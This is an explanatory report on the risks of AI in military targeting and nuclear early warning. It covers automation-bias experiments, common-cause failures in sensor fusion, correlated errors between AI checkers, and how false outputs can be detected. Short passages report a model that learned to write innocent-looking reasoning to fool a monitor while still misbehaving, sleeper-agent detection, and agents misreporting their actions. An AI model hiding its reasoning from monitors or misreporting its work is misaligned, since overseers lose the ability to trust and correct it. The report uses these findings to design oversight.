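These accounts are compatible. Someone failed to update a record, a program turned the record into a recommendation, and an officer approved it. It is still disputed whether people working without Maven would have noticed the school. They would have had the same bad record, but with fewer targets to get through in a day, somebody might have looked at a recent photograph. The speed probably made things worse, but nobody has shown this.

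American procedure includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone did this for the school. Even if they did, a reviewer who consulted only the target database would have found the same outdated entry the software used. Human approval adds little protection against this sort of common-cause failure.

Since the strike, Palantir has upgraded Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation, Keating reports. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has tightened its procedures and uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). How much this helps depends on which data the added software checks. Comparing the target with public maps, as some targeting experts have suggested, might well have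 flagged the school, while rereading the old database would have confirmed the mistake.

### An AI warning that the evidence contradicts

Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person acts on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The ship report would be an error of commission, and so would the Minab strike if Maven recommended the school. Incidents like these show that such errors happen, but estimating how often requires experiments, because only an experimenter knows how many wrong outputs people received.

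The experiment closest to nuclear warning, from an undergraduate thesis, put 113 people in a position like Petrov's. Each participant went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch, and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

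One group worked from the indicators alone. The other two also saw a risk assessment presented as the output of a language model trained on military data, but the experimenter controlled its content. One of these groups received sound assessments in all four early crises, while the other received three sound assessments and one that was obviously wrong. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the supposed AI gave a 67 per cent chance of attack and recommended a nuclear first strike.

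Among people whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen the AI fail once. This last result matters mainly for training.

The effect is large, but the groups were so small that the gap between 8.8 and 31.4 per cent represents the choices of roughly eight people. About two-thirds of the participants reported no relevant expertise, and only one of the five crises tested their response to bad advice. No group received the same bad advice from a human expert, so it is unclear whether participants deferred to the AI because it was an AI or because any confident adviser that had already given good advice four times would have swayed them.

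The experimenter also gave the task to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Neither launched in the fifth crisis when it wasn't shown the AI's assessment. When shown it after four sound assessments, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four of ten. Both models are now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. They do suggest that, before anyone uses one AI to check another, it is worth testing whether the checker still finds the error after seeing the first AI's conclusion.

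### Nine countries, then West Point

The largest experiment on the subject used a simpler task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones. Participants practised on five pictures, then judged ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, they received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could then change their answer. The recommendation was right half the time. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser to participants as either extensively tested or still in training.

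Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most, as they had expected. After AI advice, people with the least AI background changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. People also switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and less often when they had done well during practice.

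These rates measure how often people changed an answer, for better or worse, so they are not rates of automation bias. The participants also did little better than guessing, averaging 2.65 correct answers on five practice pictures when chance would give 2.5. People who are that bad at a task have good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. The experiment shows that background and confidence affect how much people rely on AI, but it doesn't show what a skilled radar analyst would do when a program's answer differs from her own.

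In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with the 702 people in the earlier sample who had been to university and were no older than 25. On the easier pictures, where a careful person could see the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians.

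Those percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right. Looking only at wrong advice, and adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. The cadets did about twice as well, but they still followed wrong advice about one time in twelve, even though the pictures showed the right answer.

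The cadets also paid attention to the right information, which was how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers after 8.5 per cent of recommendations from a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent from one still in training. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference to them. The matched civilians barely responded to either.

The result is encouraging about future officers, but it is weaker evidence of why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues lean towards crediting military training, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets also knew more about AI and were far better at recognising aircraft, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the cadets' advantage, but five pictures are a rough measure of skill. In addition, the civilians took the test in 2022, before most people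 had used a chatbot, and fewer than half of the cadets invited chose to take part.

### Distrust

People can also reject a machine that is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and acted on their own wrong judgement. Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite mistake, trusting a machine that is wrong. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The Patriot crews defaulted to the automated settings, as was their established practice, and like the Vincennes crew they had trained on their systems.

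Staff at a nuclear warning centre who distrust their systems could dismiss a real attack, a danger that worried the Pentagon after the false alarms of 1980. They could also ignore a program that has correctly reported a broken sensor.

Distrust of AI is difficult to measure. Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that distrust was much more common than excessive trust. The paper describes these as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but it reports too many trials for that. If 236 cadets each judged five easy pictures and received AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice, and the AI should have contradicted the cadets in only about half of them. The paper reports 516. The 45 per cent therefore seems to include people who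 had the right answer, heard the AI agree, and kept it. Keeping an answer the AI agreed with isn't distrust, so the figure cannot show how common distrust was. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI.

A workshop on nuclear crises suggests that the same person can trust AI both too much and too little during one exercise. Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, brought together strategic analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. Groups worked through a simulated crisis three times, first with ordinary intelligence and diplomacy, then with deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption, and finally with added software that warned them of possible bias. Participants trusted the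 AI when it supported what they already thought and dismissed it when it didn't. Some said it had given them confidence, while others complained that they did not know what it was optimising for.

The workshop produced no error rates, and every group did the rounds in the same order, so practice could explain some of the changes between rounds. Still, selective trust would be a serious problem for human checking, because an officer who expects an attack may accept a false warning and then reject the correction, even if both come from the same system.

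### From volunteers to warning crews

Almost none of the participants in these experiments had worked in a warning centre, and their mistakes could not hurt anyone. There are good reasons to think real crews would do better. They know their sensors, they practise, and they would pay far more attention to a possible nuclear attack than a volunteer pays to a survey. Senior officials may also be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. The cadets' results fit this view, since people with more knowledge of AI and more skill at the task made fewer errors.

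Other differences could make real officers rely on AI more than the participants did. Stress, time pressure and complicated information tend to increase reliance on machines. Participants in the Petrov-like experiment could read every indicator that the AI had supposedly used, while a real system might draw on thousands, too many for anyone to check in a few minutes. Participants had also had only four good experiences with the AI, while a warning officer might have had four thousand.

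Long experience with a reliable system could be the most important difference. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. The adviser in the aircraft experiments was wrong half the time, and nobody would install such a program for nuclear warning. Engineers will try to make failures very rare, and crews will have more reason to stop checking with each year that passes without one.

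The aircraft experiments also tested only errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong answer from the AI. Participants always gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, so they had to look at the picture first. In a warning centre, if a filter removed a real missile, people would have no first answer of their own. Kahn and colleagues say their design could not measure such errors of omission, and the Petrov-like experiment did not test them either. The best evidence on human checking therefore does not cover the failure that an AI filter is most likely to hide.

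Language models raise a further problem because their answers are well written and include reasons. Defense One (2026) reports that Wharton researchers found that users of language models spent less and less time checking results, and relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". They did not test warning crews, but an intelligence officer reading a summary from a language model does much the same thing as an office worker reading one.

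Most of the experiments also tested people alone, whereas crews work in groups. In 1980 several command posts compared what they saw, which helped expose the fault. But groups can also suppress doubt. Participants in the nuclear workshop noted that hierarchy could silence dissenters, and that confident speakers often shaped the decision more than the data did. If an AI's assessment is already on the screen when the general joins the call, a junior officer who disagrees has to contradict both the AI and the general.

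Like the people in these studies, nuclear crews probably sometimes follow a machine against evidence they can see, and are probably more likely to do so when it has a good record. The sizes of the effects do not carry over, so a risk assessment for a warning centre should not use the figures of 8 per cent or 31 per cent. Estimating the real rate would require testing serving crews on their own equipment, with failures rare enough to surprise them. Any nuclear command that has done such tests has kept the results secret.

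### People also err without AI

Defenders of military AI can reply that people made all these mistakes long before AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former air force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating, "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers." Such officers did not question where their data came from or explain how uncertain it was. In Minab, it was people who failed to update the database. In the Petrov-like experiment, 8.8 per cent of the people without AI ordered a nuclear first strike on weak evidence.

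The reply is right that a fair test must compare people using AI with the same people working without it or with a human adviser. The aircraft experiments included a human adviser, and the cadets followed the AI about as often as the human analyst, in 6.5 per cent of cases compared with 6.1 per cent. The Vincennes crew would have done better to trust their computer, and a program that is usually right could reduce total errors even if people failed to catch the few it made.

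There is little field evidence on this point. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the American military's early use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians, which rose after its introduction. Other things were changing in that war too, so the rise does not show that AI caused it. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that AI makes targeting more careful.

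Blaming automation bias can also understate commanders' responsibility. Keating recalls reports that Israeli personnel in Gaza often served as a "rubber stamp" for an AI system called Lavender, which reportedly made errors up to 10 per cent of the time. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, operators who approved doubtful targets were following a policy that teaching them to be more sceptical would not have changed.

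Schneider thinks AI makes an old weakness worse, because it is "so much easier to be confident in the assessment" and harder to see where the data came from. The ship report fits this view. A careless analyst without a chatbot might also have misread the manifest, but would have had to invent and write the supporting argument, and might have noticed the problem while doing so.

An AI system can also make the same mistake at every command post that uses it. Two tired officers at different posts will usually make different mistakes, and one can correct the other. They lose that protection if both are reading the same program's output. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that relying too heavily on AI, even when other evidence contradicts it, could lead to accidental escalation.

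## How can a false AI output be detected in time?

When every command post reads the output of the same program, crews cannot catch its mistakes by comparing screens. They need to get evidence from outside the program within minutes.

Some detection methods work within seconds of a warning, while others look for faults in the months before one, when it is better to find them. No government is known to have published error rates for any of these methods in a nuclear warning system. The available figures come from question-answering language models, a simulated spacecraft and image classifiers. They are good evidence of how each method fails, but not of how often it would fail in a warning centre.

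### Going back to the sensors

The most direct method is to compare the AI's output with the raw data. Engineers give the crew a second feed from each sensor that bypasses the AI. When the AI reports a missile, an officer looks for its heat in the satellite data and then for its echo in the radar data, and compares the times, positions and directions with the AI's track. If the AI shows 200 missiles and working sensors show none, the AI is almost certainly wrong, as the warning displays were in June 1980.

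Officers also have to check the detections that the AI rejected, in case it discarded a real missile. Nobody can review them all, but a simple rule-based program could alert the crew to any that moves like a missile, and officers could examine a random sample of the rest.

The comparison cannot catch a fault in the sensor itself, which was Petrov's problem in 1983, or data that an adversary falsified before it reached the crew. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) warn in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* that attackers could spoof data sets or break into the data flows that feed an AI component. *Meaningful human command* (2023) points out that a clever adversary could plant false evidence in several types of data at once.

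Raw data may also mean little to a person. An AI program might find a faint missile by combining thousands of weak signals, none of which looks like a missile by itself. The crew could not easily tell such a detection from an error, so checking the raw data is least useful for missiles that people would struggle to find without AI. Agahi describes a narrower check, in which software compares the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. A match is useful evidence, but a mismatch doesn't prove a false alarm, because the missile might be a new type.

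### What two alarms are worth

Two-sensor confirmation requires two independent sensor systems, according to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*. A worked example shows how much this independence matters. The real numbers are secret, so the example uses invented ones that keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose the odds that an attack is under way are one to a million. Each of two sensors detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time. Under Bayes' rule, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by the chance of an alarm during an attack divided by the chance of an alarm without one. For one sensor, that ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.001, or 990. Its alarm therefore raises the odds to 990 to a million, a chance of about 0.1 per cent. The alarm is almost certainly false even though the sensor is rarely wrong, because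 attacks are so much rarer than false alarms.

If the other sensor also gives an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the odds rise by another factor of 990, to about 980,000 to a million. That is a probability of about 49 per cent.

Now let both data streams pass through one AI component. With probability *c*, the component fails in a way that produces false alarms from both sensors together. With probability 1 − *c* it works, and each sensor can still give a false alarm by itself with probability *f*, so both do so with probability *f*². Adding the two cases gives the joint false-alarm rate:

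*c* + (1 − *c*)*f*²

With *c* at 0.0001 and *f* at 0.001, the rate at which both sensors give a false alarm together is 0.0001 plus slightly less than 0.000001, or about 0.000101. Both sensors give an alarm in 98.01 per cent of attacks. Dividing 0.9801 by 0.000101 gives about 9,700, so after two alarms the odds of a real attack are 9,700 to a million, or about 1 per cent. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 times therefore lowers the chance that two alarms mean a real attack from 49 per cent to 1 per cent, although the crew's screens look identical in both cases.

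The starting odds matter too. During a serious crisis they might be one to a thousand.

| Evidence | Chance of attack, starting at one to a million | Chance of attack, starting at one to a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two independent alarms | 49% | 99.9% |
| Two alarms, with a possible shared fault | 1% | 91% |

In the crisis column, an officer who didn't know about the shared component would think the chance of a false alarm was about one in a thousand when it was nearly one in ten. The table also shows that the estimate depends heavily on the starting odds, which nobody can measure. Two competent officers could draw very different conclusions from the same alarms because they disagreed about the politics.

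### One fault behind both alarms

The shared fault is a common-cause failure, and better sensors do little to reduce it. If engineers made each sensor's false alarms ten times rarer, alarms from two independent sensors would mean a 99 per cent chance of attack in the peacetime example. If the sensors still shared the component, two alarms would mean about a 1 per cent chance, as before. A third sensor whose data passed through the same component would not help either.

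Testing each sensor separately would barely reveal the shared fault, because in the example it raises each sensor's false-alarm rate only from 0.1 to 0.11 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the fault occurs less than once in 10,000 trials, testers would need to run about 30,000 realistic trials without seeing it.

AI that fuses sensor data can create such a fault in several ways. In the simplest case, one program combines both streams into one track, so any error in the program looks like an object both sensors have detected. A program could also use the satellite's detection to direct the radar software to a location and make it accept a fainter echo there. The radar's "confirmation" would then partly repeat the satellite's mistake. Even two separate programs could make the same errors if their makers trained them on the same simulated attacks.

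Saltini and colleagues describe an American attack-assessment system that already collects all the raw warning data and analyses them to characterise the threat. They expect AI-driven fusion to reduce false alarms and speed up confirmation. The Pentagon also has a strategy for linking the command systems of all its forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that AI is central to the strategy's plans for making sense of data, and that integrating NC3 is one of its five lines of effort. Neither source shows that the sensors have lost their independence, since a fused picture can exist alongside separate displays.

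Fusing satellite and radar data can help separate warheads from decoys and show where the warheads are heading. The safest arrangement is probably to let the satellite and radar crews each judge whether there is an attack before their data are combined, and then to use the fused data to describe it.

### Asking a second AI

A second AI might check the first, but the same arithmetic applies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two checkers that wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept the same false claim at a rate of:

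*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With error rates of 10 and 5 per cent, the joint error rate is 0.5 per cent if the errors are independent and 5 per cent if they overlap completely. For the missile-warning example, this formula gives a correlation of only about 0.09, which was enough to reduce the figure from 49 per cent to 1 per cent.

Correlations between AI models are usually larger. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on true and false statements and found average error correlations of about 0.25 to 0.28. Pairing models from different makers, which many engineers would do to reduce this correlation, did little to stop both models from accepting the same false statement. When the researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity, one method showed that such pairing cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements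 that both models accepted only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. By another method, that share rose slightly.

Larger panels have the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of items. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on the same mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2 per cent, more than double the 2.3 per cent predicted from correlations between pairs of models. That result rests on only 17 problems, and a wrong answer key would have produced the same pattern. Still, it suggests that testing models two at a time can understate how often every model on a panel fails at once.

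A warning officer's job is closer to forecasting than to mathematics. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three well-known models, and puts the usual figure among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models also tend to make more similar mistakes, so progress in AI may not solve the problem. None of these experiments used sensor data, and two programs built on different principles could well make less similar mistakes.

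A second AI is therefore much more useful when it disagrees with the first than when it agrees, because disagreement gives the crew a reason to look harder. One easy improvement is to ask each model about a statement and its opposite, for example that an object is climbing and that it is falling. A model that accepts both must be wrong about at least one, so the crew can detect the mistake without knowing the right answer. But this test doesn't catch a model whose wrong answers are consistent with each other.

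### Inputs unlike the training data

An AI component is most likely to fail on inputs unlike its training data, so engineers can monitor its inputs as well as its outputs. In this method, commonly called out-of-distribution detection, they record what normal data look like, score how unusual each new input is, and set the system to warn the crew when the score exceeds a threshold.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, tried eight such detectors on nine kinds of fault in a simulated lunar lander. They scored each detector by AUROC, the chance that it rates a faulty moment as more unusual than a normal one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For random noise in the readings, the best score was 0.999 and the alarm came almost at once. When the lander received old readings as if they were current, the best score was only 0.697, and the detector that achieved it took an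 average of 323 of the simulation's remaining 334 steps to raise an alarm.

A detector can score well and still raise the alarm too late. On gradual drift, the best detector scored 0.869, but its alarm came on average after 326 of the 334 steps, because the researchers had set a cautious threshold to avoid false alarms. An alarm that late would be useless for nuclear warning. A lower threshold would have given earlier alarms but more false ones. *Von Mises Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a car radar that has lost some of its receiver channels.

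Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, which is that many detectors rely on what a classifier has learned, and a classifier learns only the differences it needs for its task. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Because it had not needed to learn to tell dogs from cats, the dogs looked like normal input, and a standard detector scored 0.537, barely better than guessing. A program trained to separate missiles from aircraft could likewise classify something that is neither with high confidence. The objection applies less to detectors that model the sensor data themselves, although Li and colleagues find limits in some of those too.

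A nuclear crisis would be a hard test for these detectors. In Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that wrote its policies on autonomous weapons, points out that there is no training data for nuclear war. He warns that a system could be accurate throughout peacetime and then fail when a crisis produced conditions it had never seen. A detector might flag those conditions as unusual. But if both sides were moving forces and jamming radars, it would flag almost every input, and the crew could not use the flags to work out which output was wrong.

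### How sure is the machine?

Crews could check outputs selectively if the AI's stated confidence were reliable. A system's confidence is calibrated when, for example, about 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right. Engineers calibrate a system by comparing its stated confidence with known results and correcting the difference.

Language models vary a great deal in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them on 200 multiple-choice questions. Five scored worse on calibration than someone who guessed at random and claimed 25 per cent confidence. The best two did about as well as a human volunteer.

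Newer models still make confident mistakes. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, a small company study, Sánchez (2026) had six leading models answer questions from folders of financial documents. The stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was about 98 per cent, but it was right about 82 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when it received only the relevant documents, and overconfident by about five points when the folder also held irrelevant ones. Sánchez acknowledges that the exact figures depend on how strictly one grades the answers.

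The gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy can be much wider on problems that nobody has solved. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 87 open conjectures in geometry. The model estimated its chance of success at 62 per cent on average and solved 10 per cent of them. Missile warning is a different task, but it also lacks past answers that would show how often a model is right.

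One plausible explanation, given in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), is that a language model generates its stated confidence the same way as its other text, having learned from how people express confidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training turned most of a model's confident errors into low-confidence ones. But calibration tends to get worse when conditions change, which is when a warning crew would need it.

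Even well-calibrated confidence can mislead if the test cases were unrealistic. Suppose half the cases in a test are attacks, and a program correctly learns to assign 99 per cent confidence to an attack when it detects a certain pattern. The pattern is 99 times more likely to appear in an attack than otherwise. If the chance of an attack is one in a million beforehand, seeing the pattern raises it only to about one in 10,000. Engineers can calibrate a program's confidence that an object is a missile, because many countries test missiles, but they can't calibrate its confidence that a nuclear attack has begun.

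On 5 October 1960, an American radar reported missiles coming from Siberia at the highest alarm level. According to an account quoted in *Man and Machine* (2013), that level meant a 99.9 per cent likelihood of attack. The usual explanation is that the radar had picked up echoes from the rising Moon. Because its designers had not allowed for such echoes, the 99.9 per cent figure did not include the chance that they would cause a false alarm.

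### Questions with known answers

Engineers can also look for faults before a crisis by regularly giving the AI cases whose answers they already know. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a simple version for language models. The researchers took ten easy questions, such as the capital of France, and recorded four normal answers to each. They inserted two of the questions at random into each prompt and flagged the model if its answer differed too much from the recorded ones. A warning centre would use recorded missile tests, past false alarms and simulated attacks as its test cases.

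The tests need to run all the time. Ordinary monitoring looks for crashes and delays, but a program can start giving wrong answers without either. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) puts the usual time to detect such silent changes at one day to several weeks. Regularly testing the program on cases with known answers could shorten that time a great deal, though only for the kinds of case in the test set.

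*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each updated version on a permanent set of cases and on a fresh set from changed conditions. It also proposes measuring how often the old and new versions choose different outcomes, such as answering or asking for help. If both versions sent an alert but the new one reported 200 missiles instead of two, this measure would miss the error because the outcome was the same, so somebody must also check the content.

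Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, shows that repeated testing can miss a fault. Fixed questions could reliably detect changes of a few percentage points in a model's behaviour. Kaplan then trained two small models on partly harmful medical advice. One reasoned before answering, and its answers looked normal even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. The change was clear when the same model answered with its reasoning switched off. Tests therefore need to cover every setting crews might use, including the faster ones they might choose when time is short.

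Missile-warning crews have reason to be careful with test data, since a simulated attack in the live system caused the false alarm of November 1979. Engineers can avoid this risk by testing a separate copy, but that won't reveal faults in the live system's hardware or data connections. A sensible compromise is to run most tests on the copy and a few harmless ones on the live system, marked as tests on every display. Even a test message meant to be harmless can cause a false alarm, as NORAD's filler message did in June 1980.

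### Where did that sentence come from?

An AI summary can contain invented claims even when every sensor works, so it needs a different check. The AI attaches a source to each claim, and a person or another program then finds the relevant passage and decides whether it supports the claim. Unsupported claims come out of the summary or go to an analyst.

An intelligence officer cannot assume that an AI-written report with a long list of sources is well supported. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) examined research reports by 14 models. For the leading models of the time, more than 94 per cent of the links worked and more than 80 per cent led to a page on the right subject, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the cited facts. Accuracy fell as the models searched more. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool uses from 2 to 150,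 accuracy fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. An AI did the grading, after people had reviewed a sample of its judgements, and newer models may do better.

Sánchez distinguishes a citation from a "receipt", which another person can check against a fixed copy of the document. While helping to write the study, Fable 5 produced accurate tables and three false statements about the study's design, all in the same confident tone. Sánchez found the errors by challenging inconsistencies and checking the documents. This is only one case, but it shows why each claim needs its own receipt.

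Tracing claims to their sources could have exposed the false report about the Chinese ship. It would not have saved the school in Minab, because the source itself was wrong. Tracing shows whether a source supports a claim, but not whether the source is right or whether the AI left out relevant facts.

Checking can be quick. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) notes that small verification programs match large models at judging whether a source supports a claim, at a fraction of the cost. These programs could screen a summary before it reached an officer. In the minutes after a missile warning, though, people would have time to check only one or two important claims themselves.

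### A record of what an agent did

An AI agent can take a wrong action and still give a reasonable account of it. To detect this, engineers use a separate recorder that the agent cannot alter. It stores every file the agent opens, command it gives and change it makes. Software compares each entry with the agent's permissions and raises an alarm about anything outside them. A person then compares the agent's final report with the record. For example, if a maintenance agent has marked a missile fault as repaired, there should be a work order and a new test result.

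When several agents work together, the record can also show where an error began. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), people compared sentences in AI research reports with the planning agent's plan, the research agents' notes and the list of verified sources. If a false claim appears in none of these, the agent that wrote the report probably introduced it.

The number of entries to review is a serious obstacle. In Sánchez's study, the agents used their tools between 16 and 26 times on average to answer one question from a full folder. At that rate, an agent answering a few hundred questions a day would produce thousands of entries, too many for an officer to read as they arrive. Automatic alarms help with forbidden actions, but an agent can also do harm through permitted ones, such as changing a correct record to a wrong one.

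Reading the agent's written reasoning might reveal its intentions, but training can make this evidence unreliable. Kaplan cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a model lost points in training whenever a monitor caught misbehaviour in its reasoning. The model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and went on misbehaving. The record of the agent's actions is therefore stronger evidence than its explanation. Reviewing that record suits maintenance and planning, where people have hours or days, much better than the delivery of a launch order.

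### Attacks that nobody sees

A missed attack sets off no alarm and could leave leaders with no time to protect themselves or their forces. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) notes that AI might reduce missed attacks as well as false alarms, and that a missed attack could make a nuclear first strike more likely to succeed. A safeguard against false alarms would not be worth having if it worked by ignoring real missiles.

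Requiring two alarms means missing more real attacks. In the worked example, one sensor misses 1 per cent of attacks, but the crew misses about 2 per cent if both sensors must give an alarm. If the crew instead begins a review after either alarm, both sensors miss only 1 attack in 10,000, but there are about twice as many false alarms to review as with one sensor. It makes sense to begin a review after one alarm and to require independent confirmation before anyone treats the attack as real.

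A shared AI component can also weaken this protection. Suppose a filter wrongly removes one real attack in a thousand from both data streams. The joint miss rate, calculated with the same formula as the joint false-alarm rate, then rises from one in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000. More sensitive sensors would not prevent these additional misses, because the filter would still discard the attacks.

Common performance scores can hide such failures. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) shows that AUROC, as researchers usually apply it to programs that find objects in images, does not count unknown objects that the program misses. A contractor could therefore report an excellent score for a filter that missed a new kind of missile. Test reports should state how many of the objects in the test images the program failed to mark at all.

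Crews could look for missed detections by checking the AI against the space launches and missile tests that countries carry out throughout the year. People often know about these launches from announcements or other intelligence, so crews could investigate whenever the AI did not detect one. These launches would not show how the AI handles hundreds of missiles at once, or one fired by a submarine from an unexpected direction. Those cases can only be tested in simulations, which include only what their designers thought of.

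Setting an alarm's threshold is partly a value judgment. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) describes a model that updates the probability of a crisis with each new signal, then selects an alert by weighing the harm of false alarms against the harm of missed events. The method makes this trade-off explicit, but someone must still decide how many false alarms would be as bad as one missed attack.

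Fault detectors make mistakes too. An adversary who disturbed the data just enough to trigger one might persuade a crew to dismiss a correct warning. In the exercise run by Wehsener and colleagues, players already trusted human sources more than AI ones, and the researchers warn that poisoned data could paralyse decisions as well as cause escalation. An alert about the AI is a reason to doubt its output, but the raw sensor data may still show an attack.

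## When must a human intervene, and what may they do?

A crew that doubts an AI output must act on that doubt. In June 1980, no checklist let an officer declare that he distrusted his display. An intervention criterion would close that gap by setting in advance a condition under which a named person must question, override or switch off an AI component.

No nuclear-armed state appears to have published such criteria for AI. The closest public document is a 2011 American instruction for missile-warning crews.

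### What the rule has to contain

A usable rule for intervention has five parts: a trigger that anyone on watch can observe, a named person who decides, a time limit, a list of permitted actions, and a default if time runs out and doubt remains.

The rule for intervening should specify an observable event, such as the AI reporting a missile that a working radar should have detected a minute ago and has not. Two officers looking at the same screen are much less likely to disagree about that than about whether the AI "seems unreliable." The rule must also name the person who intervenes, because several command posts watch the same warning and each may wait for another to speak. According to a Cold War description in Air & Space Forces Magazine, NORAD's Command Director had the equivalent job. He contacted sensor sites around the world and then told everyone on the conference call whether a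 launch threatened North America. The same officer could handle disputes about an AI display, with a deputy at another site in case the line is dead.

Without a time limit, checking can continue until it is too late to affect the decision. The list of permitted actions lets a junior officer act without asking for approval, and it stops him from switching off something that other posts depend on. The default matters most when time is shortest, because many checks will then end without an answer.

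### What American crews already have in writing

Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines a redacted STRATCOM document that his organisation, the Nautilus Institute, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. A later version may have replaced it. Its most specific rules about errors apply to theatre warning, which alerts American forces abroad to missiles fired at them. Theatre warning is separate from the strategic system that informs the president, but the two share satellites and some ground stations. The rules include these:

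- If an outage lasts, or is likely to last, more than two minutes, the warning station must immediately report it, with the cause and the expected time of repair.
- A station that has released a false report must immediately send a cancellation and announce it on a voice conference.
- If a fault keeps producing errors, the station must stop the false data from going out, if necessary by disabling its own dissemination system until somebody has fixed the problem.
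- In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the button twice. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one.

The third rule is the most useful precedent for AI because it shows that a warning organisation can trust a small unit to cut off its own output. For strategic warning, the instruction also requires STRATCOM to take over the assessment of an attack if the responsible command cannot make one.

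These rules mostly apply after someone has discovered the error. The instruction defines a false report as one that did not meet the release criteria or described an event that did not happen. That definition is little help to an officer who is still trying to find out whether the event happened. The two-action rule guards against accidental input, but not against an operator who believes a wrong AI output and so takes both actions deliberately.

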